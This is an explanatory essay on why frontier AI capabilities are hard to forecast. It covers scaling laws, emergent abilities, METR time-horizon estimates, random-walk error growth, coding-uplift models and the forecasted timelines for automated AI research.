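Multiple-choice scores should be easy to predict, since the model only has to give the correct answer a higher probability than the others. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the calculation from loss to test score to find where predictability is lost. Using five model families and twelve benchmarks, they measured how closely the result on each question tracked computing power.

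The researchers first took the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it might write. On a benchmark of school science questions, this measure had a correlation above 0.75 with computing power for about 90% of the questions. They then divided the probability by the total for all the listed answers, and the share of questions above 0.75 fell to 40%. The share fell further when they converted the result to accuracy, which records only whether the top-ranked answer is right.

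Test scores are hard to predict mainly because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong answer 1%, so it gets the question right. A larger model gives them 4% and 5%, so it gets the question wrong, even though it gives the right answer twice the probability. To predict the score, an engineer also has to predict how the probabilities of wrong answers will change, which the scaling law for loss doesn't cover. Schaeffer and colleagues think it may be possible to find scaling laws for the wrong answers.

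### Thirty steps in a row

Most useful work takes many steps. If a model completes each step with probability p, the steps are independent, and one failure ruins the job, the chance of finishing n steps is pⁿ.

| Success on each step | Success on a 30-step job |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 97% | 40% |
| 99% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

A nine-point rise in accuracy on single steps, from 90% to 99%, turns a model that nearly always fails the job into one that usually finishes it. It also lengthens the job that the model can finish half the time from six or seven steps to about 69. This is one way steady progress on single steps could produce fast growth in METR's time horizon.

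Small forecasting errors grow in the same way. An engineer who correctly predicts that a model will succeed at 97% of steps, give or take one point, can only say that it will finish the 30-step job between 29% and 55% of the time. That range is too wide to tell whether the model will be good only for demonstrations or will be a product some customers would pay for.

Long jobs are easier than the table implies for a model that checks its work, because it can recover from mistakes. Some failures also happen together, because a model that misunderstands the assignment will get every step wrong. An engineer would need to know how often models recover and how often failures happen together, and a test of single steps doesn't measure either.

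### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Ganguli and colleagues gave three examples of abilities that seemed to appear abruptly. One was three-digit addition. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) got less than 1% of the sums right, while a model with 13 billion got 8% and one with 175 billion got 80%. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models' results.

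A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. More than 92% of the emergent abilities previously identified in a large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the output matches the target exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first. Exact matching resembles the 30-step problem because the model must get every digit or word right.

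"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested GPT-3's arithmetic, where accuracy had seemed to jump suddenly as models got larger. When answers were scored by how many characters were wrong, instead of whether the whole answer was right, the models improved steadily with size. With more test questions, the small models, which had seemed unable to do the sums at all, turned out to be right more often than chance. The earlier tests had too few questions to detect this.

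As a rough check, if each answer has three digits and the errors are independent, the addition success rates of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to 22%, 43% and 93% accuracy per digit. Accuracy per digit still rises fast, but much less steeply than the success rate, so the scoring rule explains a good part of the jump in this example, though perhaps not all of it.

The argument helps forecasters only if they can measure something that changes more smoothly than success on the whole task. At 50% reliability per step, a model would finish a 30-step job about once in a billion attempts, too rarely for any practical test to detect. Measuring each step separately would work if forecasters knew what the steps were. The steps are easy to list for adding numbers, but would be much harder to list for having a good research idea.

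Later work also weakened the claim that smoother scoring restores predictability. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found that the Brier score, although smoother than accuracy, was hardly more predictable than the measure it was derived from. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained models that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. Some seeds produced a smooth trend and others a sudden breakthrough. On some tasks the models split into a group that had the ability and a group that didn't, even under continuous measures of loss.

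*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports a likely mechanism. Attention is the part of a model that determines which earlier words affect its next prediction. The experiments used ten random versions of each model size, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Models gained abilities suddenly when they learned the attention pattern that the task needed. Larger models were more likely to learn it, but the timing depended partly on chance.

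This suggests a compromise between the two sides. The chance that a model acquires an ability may rise smoothly with size, even though any one model either has it or lacks it. An engineer could then forecast the probability but not whether a particular model will have the ability, and a company usually trains its largest model only once. It is uncertain how much this matters for frontier models, because the models in the 2026 experiments were at least hundreds of times smaller than GPT-3. Luck may matter less in a model big enough to learn almost every pattern that a simple task needs.

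### How large are the errors?

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably with the loss on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, scores fell, jumped suddenly, rose and fell, varied erratically or showed no trend.

Small changes in the experimental set-up altered the results. On a conversational question-answering test, the choice between measuring loss on web text or on computer code changed which of two training datasets looked better. Performance on one common-sense test followed a clear trend in one research group's experiments but no consistent trend in another's. However, Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable only if a simple transformation turned its curve into a straight line, so a task with a smooth S-shaped curve could count as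 unpredictable. They also relied on two existing sets of experiments, and they expect that better methods may overcome some of the problems.

Researchers at Apple have since made a good case for predictability. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss altogether and related accuracy Q directly to computing power:

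−log Q = A / C^α

Here A and α are constants that they fitted for each benchmark, after adjusting multiple-choice scores for guessing. The formula allows an S-shaped curve. They fitted it to smaller models and used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computing power. The average error across twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points. The error was 0.5 points on a science test and 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Predicting the loss first and then the score from the loss was less accurate, because the errors of the two stages add up.

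An average error of two points is small enough for most planning, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers kept the same model design and mixture of training text, and they left out results less than five points above random guessing, so they were forecasting abilities that had already begun to show. Under such conditions, the loss itself may be a good guide to what a model can do. According to Lourie and colleagues, models with equal loss and the same training data have equal abilities, including abilities nobody could have named beforehand.

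Outsiders don't know how companies train their models, so they have to forecast with less information. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores for thousands of public models after post-training. For each amount of pretraining, they estimated the score that only the best 2% of models exceed. They then checked whether this limit held for models released in the following three months. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models within the limit was no more than two percentage points away from the expected 98%. In mathematics, the limit kept rising.

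This is close to a twelve-week forecast and fairly successful, but less impressive than it sounds. Zhang and colleagues tested the limit only at amounts of computing power that the earlier models had already covered. Their average error across the six benchmarks was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a method that ignored computing power.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six forecasting methods on 38 older models. The best one predicted a combined index of benchmark scores from a model's release date, then used the index to predict a single benchmark. Its typical error for leading models was about 8 points, against more than 12 for predicting the benchmark directly from the date. An index based on users' preferences between chatbots did almost as well, at 9.5 points. The researchers used this second index to forecast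 January 2026 scores for agents, which are models that work through a task with software tools. Those forecasts can now be compared with the AI Digest survey and the actual results.

| Benchmark | Forecast by Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Result at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73, with simple tools | 1.1 | 1.13 |

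A curve fitted to dates and chatbot ratings did about as well as several hundred informed people on the first two benchmarks, and made nearly the same mistakes. The RE-Bench forecast isn't a fair comparison, because there were no public results with better tools to fit the curve to. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative, since it didn't account for models that use more computing power while answering.

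The forecast error is about two points for someone who controls the training and changes only its size. For an outsider with a list of release dates, it is about eight points, and 16 on the worst of the new benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used in large training runs doubles about every nine months. At that rate, the 6.7-fold increase in Apple's test would take about two years. No frontier company keeps the same training method for that long, so engineers can't assume a two-point error when they forecast scores two years ahead.

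### When the training method changes

Reasoning models are the clearest example. The scaling law for loss describes how well a model predicts text, but reinforcement learning can make the model much better at solving problems without improving its text predictions. Someone tracking only the loss would therefore have had no warning of o3's problem-solving ability.

The change also meant that a larger training run no longer reliably produced a better model. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, OpenAI focused on post-training because extra compute brought better returns there. OpenAI could not yet run post-training on the scale of GPT-4.5's pretraining, so GPT-5 used less training compute in total. A forecaster who ranked models by training compute would have put GPT-5 behind GPT-4.5, which was released five months earlier.

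Researchers have begun to find scaling laws for reinforcement learning too. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve to R, the share of problems that a model solves:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the share at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the computing power at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The researchers leave out the early part of a run because the fit works only after it, and they test the fit on new problems of the same kind as those in training. An engineer can use the fit to decide whether a run is worth continuing, but it helps much less with a method that nobody has tried.

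The ceiling is particularly hard to estimate. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that R usually flattens so late that most researchers can't afford to reach that point. Before then, a formula with no ceiling, in which R rises by the same amount with each doubling of C, fits the data about as well as one with a ceiling. Predictions for up to twice the computing power were highly reliable for mathematics and average scores, but more erratic for coding and planning. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's loss across a ten-thousandfold increase in computing power. These are only the ranges that researchers tested, but the difference between them is enormous, and frontier companies now depend heavily on reinforcement learning.

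### Abilities that nobody had looked for

Engineers can also be wrong about what a model can do after they have built it, because a language model accepts any text as input and nobody can test everything it might do. Ganguli and colleagues found that ordinary language models could work as simple recommendation systems, although nobody had designed them for that, and that larger models did it better. They also report that players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, worked out how to make it discuss any subject they liked.

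Better elicitation, meaning better prompts, tools and software around a model, can matter more than a new model. Pimpale and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a few simple tools, and it solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. The best public system built on the same model solved 62.2%. The 29-point difference is more than three times the typical error of their forecasting method.

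A company's tests before release therefore give a minimum. An engineer who had accurately measured 33% would still have badly underestimated what customers could do with the model. Engineers can also overestimate a model, because the best systems often include software written for one benchmark, such as separate prompts for finding a bug and testing the repair. Some of those 29 points might disappear on tasks that software wasn't written for.

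### Two large runs that disappointed

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 after a very large pretraining run. In a video about the project, quoted on the web page *GPT 4.5*, team members said they could predict the test loss. They described the link between lower loss and greater intelligence as working "magically". They had no formula for this link and believed in it because it had held before.

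GPT-4.5 got a cool reception. Fortune (2025) reported that it cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o. OpenAI's technical paper stated that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model", but the company deleted the line within hours. *GPT 4.5* calls the model a nail in the coffin for scaling laws, while Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told the journalist Kantrowitz that it was "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm".

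Chen could be right about the loss even if customers had good reason to be unimpressed, because a scaling law doesn't predict whether people will pay 15 times as much for a somewhat better model, or whether a cheaper method will overtake it. OpenAI was already selling reasoning models by then, and *Introducing GPT-4.5* described pretraining and reasoning as complementary. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow expects large pretraining runs to return, because a model that knows more needs fewer expensive reasoning steps to reach an answer.

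The length of the run was also hard to predict. The GPT-4.5 team recalled that the estimated time to completion had once been about two years and kept changing as they fixed faults. About half the things that looked alarming during the run turned out to be harmless.

Meta's Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, did worse. It had 288 billion active parameters, and Meta trained it on more than 30 trillion tokens. The usual approximation, six calculations per parameter per token, gives about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations, twice tmychow's estimate for GPT-4. In April 2025, while still training Behemoth, Meta said that it beat GPT-4.5 and two other leading models on several science and mathematics benchmarks. Engadget's *Meta's 'Behemoth' Llama 4 model might still be months away* reported that Meta had first meant to release it that month. A year later, *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break*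 (Williams, 2026) noted that Meta had never released it.

*Llama 4*, a page of technical notes, attributes Behemoth's cancellation to poor performance. Meta has not published a loss forecast for Behemoth, so outsiders can't tell whether the loss was higher than predicted or the model performed poorly despite a loss on target. Meta's benchmark claims don't resolve this, because its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later admitted that the published Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", according to Williams.

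Both failures show that a company can spend heavily on a training run, use the best forecasting methods available, and still not know whether it will want to sell the resulting model. They don't show how often this happens, since companies cancel some models without telling anyone and have also trained many large models that worked.

### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a more general reason to expect surprises. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly affects it and nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know. To predict a discovery in full detail, a person would have to state it, and would then already have made it.

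That applies well to training methods, because a forecaster who could have written down in 2022 exactly how to train a reasoning model would have invented reasoning models. It applies less well to discoveries someone else has already made. An OpenAI engineer who had seen the early experiments could have foreseen the product, and so could an outsider who had heard about them.

People can also predict part of a discovery. In 1871, the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev used a pattern among the known elements to describe several properties of gallium, four years before anyone found it. Popper could fairly reply that Mendeleev already had the relevant knowledge, which was the pattern. But then Popper's argument rules out only predictions about the part of a discovery that doesn't follow from what people know now, and nobody can say in advance how large that part is.

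Popper's argument also doesn't rule out predicting how often discoveries come. Without knowing how any of the proofs would go, Dan Mayland gave a 40% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by 2030. Insurers similarly estimate how many houses will burn down without knowing which ones. Popper accepted that social scientists can make some predictions, such as what will happen to an economy under given conditions.

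The rate of progress is easier to predict when discoveries are small and frequent than when they are large and rare. Suppose that 40 small improvements arrive in an average year, independently of one another. About 95% of years will have between 28 and 52, so a forecast of total progress will be roughly right even if the forecaster can't predict any particular improvement. If the same progress came from one large discovery a year on average, more than a third of years would have none.

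Frontier AI has had both small gains and large discoveries. One member of the GPT-4.5 team expected gains in how efficiently models learn from data to come as "10% here, 20% there", which would make progress easier to forecast. Reasoning models were a large discovery that more than doubled the yearly rise in Epoch AI's index. A forecaster in early 2024 could have assigned a probability to a jump of that size, but had few past examples from which to estimate it.

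## How much more uncertain is twelve months than twelve weeks?

In the simplest statistical model of technological progress, a forecast four quarters ahead is about 2.2 times as uncertain as a forecast one quarter ahead. For AI the ratio could be smaller, because measurements of present ability are poor and the measurement error affects both forecasts equally. It could also be much larger if AI is changing its own rate of progress.

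### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this model on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. Each period, the logarithm of the cost changes by a steady amount plus a random shock:

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + μ + n

Here y is the logarithm of the quantity, μ is the steady growth rate (the "drift"), and n is the shock, which averages zero and has standard deviation K. The shocks are permanent, so if a discovery puts progress ahead of schedule this quarter, progress will still be ahead next quarter. Someone who fits a straight line to past data assumes instead that progress will fall back to the line after a good quarter.

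Suppose a forecaster has seen m past changes in a quantity and wants to predict its value τ periods ahead. The natural method is to average the m changes and add τ times that average to today's value. This forecast can go wrong in two ways.

- There will be τ new shocks, each with variance K². The variances of independent shocks add up, so together they contribute τK².
- The estimated growth rate is also wrong. An average of m changes has variance K²/m. The forecaster repeats the same mistake in all τ periods, which multiplies the error by τ and its variance by τ². This contributes K²τ²/m.

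The past shocks are independent of the future ones, so the two parts also add up:

variance of the error = K² (τ + τ²/m)

Farmer and Lafond multiply this variance by (m − 1)/(m − 3), because the forecaster has to estimate K from the same few changes. With 12 past quarters, the factor adds 22% to the variance at every distance, so it doesn't affect the comparison between twelve weeks and twelve months.

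The expression in brackets is 1.08 for one quarter ahead and 5.33 for four. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it grows by a factor of about 2.2. Because this error is on a log scale, a forecast that is typically wrong by a factor of 1.7 one quarter ahead will be wrong by a factor of about 3.2 a year ahead.

Error in the estimated growth rate accounts for only 25% of the variance four quarters ahead, but it would account for 50% if only four past quarters were relevant. This is a realistic concern in AI because reasoning models changed the rate of progress in late 2024, so older data are of little use for estimating the current rate.

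Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making 6,391 forecasts from many past dates, up to 20 years ahead, each using only the previous five yearly changes. The errors grew with the forecast horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but the shocks tended to persist, with good years following good years. If each shock is followed by another half its size in the next quarter, the ratio of 2.2 rises to 2.8. Some trends also broke, though not often enough to make the forecasts useless.

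AI is probably harder to forecast than most of these technologies. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies that had not clearly improved, though a forecaster at the time could not always have known to exclude them. Among the remaining 53, the technologies that improved faster also improved more erratically. The cost of DNA sequencing fell fastest, by about 57% a year, and a typical yearly shock changed it by a factor of 2.3. METR's time horizon has grown faster than any of the 53 technologies improved.

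### The time horizon after eleven weeks and after a year

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and METR put its time horizon at 4.8 hours. If the time horizon doubles every d months, then after t months it will be

h = 4.8 × 2^(t/d)

The table applies this to three doubling times: the long-run trend since 2019, the estimate Kokotajlo adopted in April 2026, and the 89 days METR (2026) found when it fitted only models released since 2024.

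| Doubling time | After 2.5 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 6.2 hours | 16 hours |
| 4 months | 7.4 hours | 38 hours |
| 89 days | 8.7 hours | 82 hours |

Opus 4.6 came out about two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. All three forecasts were below that estimate, but within METR's 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The highest forecast was only 1.4 times the lowest, too small a difference for an interval spanning more than a factor of 12 to show which doubling time was right.

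A year ahead, the highest forecast is five times the lowest. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated about a working week, close to the 38 hours in the middle row, although they used newer and longer tasks. A forecast that assumed a four-month doubling time would have been more accurate a year ahead than eleven weeks ahead. But it was hard to know to choose four months, because METR's fits in January gave doubling times of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, and a reasonable person could have picked any of them.

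Treating the jump to 12 hours as the new trend would have been a bad mistake. At 2.5-fold growth every two and a half months, the time horizon would have reached about 390 hours within a year of Opus 4.5, roughly ten times the November figure.

A measurement error stays the same size however far ahead the forecast is, but the effect of a wrong growth rate grows. METR's intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction. Forecasts that use doubling times of seven months and four months take about nine months to differ by a factor of two. Until then, a better measurement of today's models improves a forecast more than a better estimate of the growth rate does. With an interval as wide as the one for Opus 4.6, that period would last nearly two years.

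Release dates also affect forecasts most over short periods. With a four-month doubling time, the time horizon should rise by about 61% in twelve weeks. If the next model is two months late, the rise is only about 14%. Over twelve months, the expected growth is eightfold, and the same delay reduces it to a little under sixfold.

METR adds to the uncertainty by publishing some results late and skipping some models. It listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models for which it had published no time horizon. A twelve-week forecast of "the highest time horizon METR has reported" therefore depends partly on which models METR evaluates and when it publishes the results.

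### How saturation hides the present

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. Its January set had 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the length of the rest. No task was longer than 30 hours, and METR later warned that any time horizon above 16 hours was unreliable with that set. David Rein of METR called the estimate for Opus 4.6 "extremely noisy", according to Understanding AI.

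In March METR (2026) examined how much the result for Opus 4.6 depended on the method of analysis.

| Analysis | Time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 hours |
| Count all task lengths above 8 hours as 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | 9 hours |
| Use other reasonable curves | As low as about 8 hours |
| Correct for errors in the task lengths | About 8 hours, but possibly 5 to 12 |
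| Leave out publicly available tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |

In the third row, removing Opus 4.6's few failures on very easy tasks shortens its time horizon at 50% success, even though its record improves. METR's curve is built on the assumption that a capable model almost never fails such tasks. It can fit the failures only by sloping more gently, and a gentler slope reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the failures makes the curve steeper, which also nearly doubles the time horizon at 80% success.

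Just four public research-engineering tasks, out of more than 200 tasks in total, account for most of the 40% difference in the last row. Opus 4.5 solved these four between 0% and 50% of the time, and Opus 4.6 between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are genuine.

The errors in task length are large too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. METR probably overestimated the length of the tasks that appear longest, which makes the best models look better than they are.

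All these changes lower the figure, so 12 hours was probably too high. If the true time horizon was about 8 hours, Opus 4.6 was close to the four-month trend and much of February's surprise was measurement error. The alternative estimates mostly fall within METR's original interval, and METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of the methods in the table.

Adding longer tasks reduces this problem but can also change the trend. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, which alone would raise a twelve-month forecast by about half.

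The answer also depends on the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks, compared with a prior expectation of about four times. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, time horizons seem to be a half to a third as long as on METR's. The same model could therefore have a time horizon of a day on one kind of task and more than a month on another.

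METR's November update included some tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI has equal units in the way that degrees Celsius do, so statements such as "progress is exponential" are partly about the measure. If so, the random-walk formula can still estimate the error in a forecast of METR's time horizon, but it can't show that going from one hour to two is as large an improvement as going from one week to two.

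### When the growth rate itself changes

The formula also assumes that the true growth rate is constant. If the growth rate instead receives its own random shock each quarter, a shock in the first quarter affects growth in all four quarters of the year, a shock in the second affects three, and so on. The variance after a year is then 4² + 3² + 2² + 1² = 30 times the variance after one quarter, so the typical error is about 5.5 times as large.

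| Source of error | Typical error four quarters ahead, compared with one |
|---|---|
| Wrong measurement of the present | The same |
| Accumulated shocks | 2 times |
| Misjudged but constant growth rate | 4 times |
| Growth rate that changes randomly every quarter | 5.5 times |

A real forecast contains some of each. Farmer and Lafond point out that a changing growth rate can easily make errors grow this quickly, but they explained their data on 53 technologies without assuming one. AI may be different because, unlike a solar panel, it can help researchers develop its successor.

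The best evidence that the growth rate has changed is METR's autumn estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data, including test scores for three unreleased models that are better than any public one. On a graph of all the models' scores, the line becomes about twice as steep around October 2025. METR concluded that extra computing power did not explain the change. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR didn't think these could explain why it had lasted.

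Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The evidence from public models alone would make a weaker case. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could read their scores as a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no change in the underlying rate. Epoch AI has found faster progress on three measures, but they mainly concern programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies have concentrated their training.

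METR would not be surprised by any speed-up between 1.3x and 3x. At those rates, the next twelve weeks would bring 16 to 36 weeks of progress at the old pace, and the next twelve months would bring 16 to 36 months of it. The investigation took almost twelve weeks, so its estimate of the pace was already becoming outdated when METR published it.

If AI keeps speeding up AI research, each doubling of the time horizon will take less time than the one before. If the horizon starts at 4.8 hours and first doubles in four months, it will be a little over 7 hours after two and a half months, whether each later doubling takes the same time as the one before, 10% less or 20% less. After twelve months, it will be 38, 50 or 83 hours, respectively. A year-ahead forecast therefore depends heavily on which case is right, and twelve weeks of data aren't enough to tell.

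Time horizons might also grow faster for a reason unrelated to AI research. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that people can rarely split a one-hour task, such as fixing a bug, between several workers, but can usually divide a year-long project into pieces of a few weeks. An AI system that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might then manage much longer projects by assigning the pieces to copies of itself. She doubts this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well could itself be a two-month task.

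### The uplift model

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project began to rely less on the time horizon. Their forecasts centre on the "automated coder", an AI system so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They did not know what time horizon such a system would have, or even whether any finite time horizon would be enough.

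They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the simple version of their model assumes that the excess over 1 doubles at a fixed rate. If the uplift is u₀ today and the excess doubles every d months, the time until it reaches 20, their rough figure for an automated coder, is

t = d × log₂(19 / (u₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

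Anthropic's staff surveys suggest faster progress. The average estimate rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so its excess over 1 doubled about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because Mythos was ahead of the company's long-term trend. Starting from 4 with that doubling time, the model reaches 20 in about nine months, in May 2027.

Kokotajlo's lower bound for the present uplift was 1.04, based on METR's second trial with programmers, which probably underestimated the benefit. Reaching 20 from there with a five-month doubling time takes about 44 months, which moves the date to spring 2030. Most of this three-year range comes from disagreement about how much AI helps today. The target matters less, since raising it from 20 to 32, the median in the group's full model, adds three or four months to Kokotajlo's 21 months.

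Better experiments could narrow that range. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

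Anthropic released those two models about four months apart. If the same gain applied to all coding, it would raise an uplift of 2 to 3.6, and the excess over 1 would double in about three months. This is weak evidence for the faster version of the model, because the pilot covered only one task and a computer could easily score the result.

### How the dates moved during 2026

At the start of the year, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. In April they moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Part of the change came from new data, which led Kokotajlo and colleagues to shorten their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo had also thought that an automated coder would need a time horizon of three years at 80% success, but he reduced this to one year because Opus 4.6 impressed him. With a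 four-month doubling time, that judgment alone brings the date forward by about six months.

The August update moved the dates only slightly. Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolating time horizons, uplift and revenue gave him almost the same answer. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it sounds, because he chose the inputs for all three, and the group acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views. Halstead thought the model was too confident, so he lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60% to allow for unnoticed mistakes.

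METR's report on Anthropic led to the largest revision. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. A company would prefer such a system working alone to the world's best human researchers working without AI. By 10 November, Lifland and colleagues all expected one in 2027, and they gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume that companies and governments do not deliberately slow development.

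The group estimated that, with AI's help, progress was now 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched the speed-up, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

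Keeping only the futures that match new evidence is reasonable if the model is basically right. But when a model gives a probability below 4% to something that happens within three months, it may be wrong in other ways too, and the futures that remain are its most extreme ones. The group could not determine why the model had failed. Adding the assumption that the speed-up had been 1.2 in May moved the dates later again.

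Others had also underestimated the acceleration. According to Zvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Zvi thought the evidence had been visible for months and that some people were now overreacting. *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

### Limits on computing power and data

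AI research might not accelerate as quickly as coding does, because researchers also have to wait for experiments to run. Suppose that waiting takes up a share w of research time and that AI speeds up everything else by a factor u. The overall speed-up is then

S = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/u)

If w is 40%, an uplift of 2 makes research 1.4 times as fast, and an uplift of 20 makes it 2.3 times as fast. Even infinitely fast coding could not make research more than 2.5 times as fast. To go faster than that, a company would have to buy more chips or need fewer experiments.

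The same formula can be used to estimate the ceiling from the acceleration already observed. If the speed-up is 1.7 and the uplift is 4, w is about 45%, so AI could achieve a speed-up of at most 2.2. If the uplift is only 2, the same speed-up implies that w is about 18% and the ceiling is 5.7, so a smaller uplift today would leave more room for acceleration later. The calculation treats the waiting share as fixed, although AI may learn to choose better experiments or to run them with fewer chips. METR reported no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, according to Zvi, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of possible bottlenecks.

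Growth in computing power may slow as well. The AI Futures Project expects both training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in the coming years, which would slow progress, not counting any help from AI. Some recent growth also came from shifting training compute to reinforcement learning, which companies can't keep repeating. If reinforcement learning rises from 5% of training compute to 50%, it gets ten times as much computing power even with no new chips, but after that its share can at most double.

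One of the three projections in *METR Time Horizons* treats the recent doubling time of about 3.5 months as temporary, with growth returning to the old seven-month doubling time by the end of 2026. METR's November estimate of 3.6 months is evidence against a slowdown that early, but it doesn't rule out a later one.

Data could be another limit, since reinforcement learning needs a supply of problems with checkable answers. The AI Futures Project assumes in its model that data will improve in step with training methods. Lifland guesses that modelling data separately would make the predicted dates a little later, especially if artificial training data turns out to be unreliable.

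AI may also be improving faster on benchmarks than on ordinary work, as Naam argues from data inside OpenAI and Google. Redwood Research also finds a gap between benchmarks and real company tasks but does not see it growing quickly. If Naam is right that the gap is widening, the uplift model's dates will be too early even if METR's time horizon stays exactly on trend.

These limits could delay full automation for many years, but the chance of an early surprise still wouldn't be negligible. Suppose a forecaster's median date for full automation is 2040, but they also see a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. If that chance is spread evenly over the time remaining, it is about 10% for the next twelve months and a little over 2% for the next twelve weeks.

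## How do companies plan products and investments they cannot forecast?

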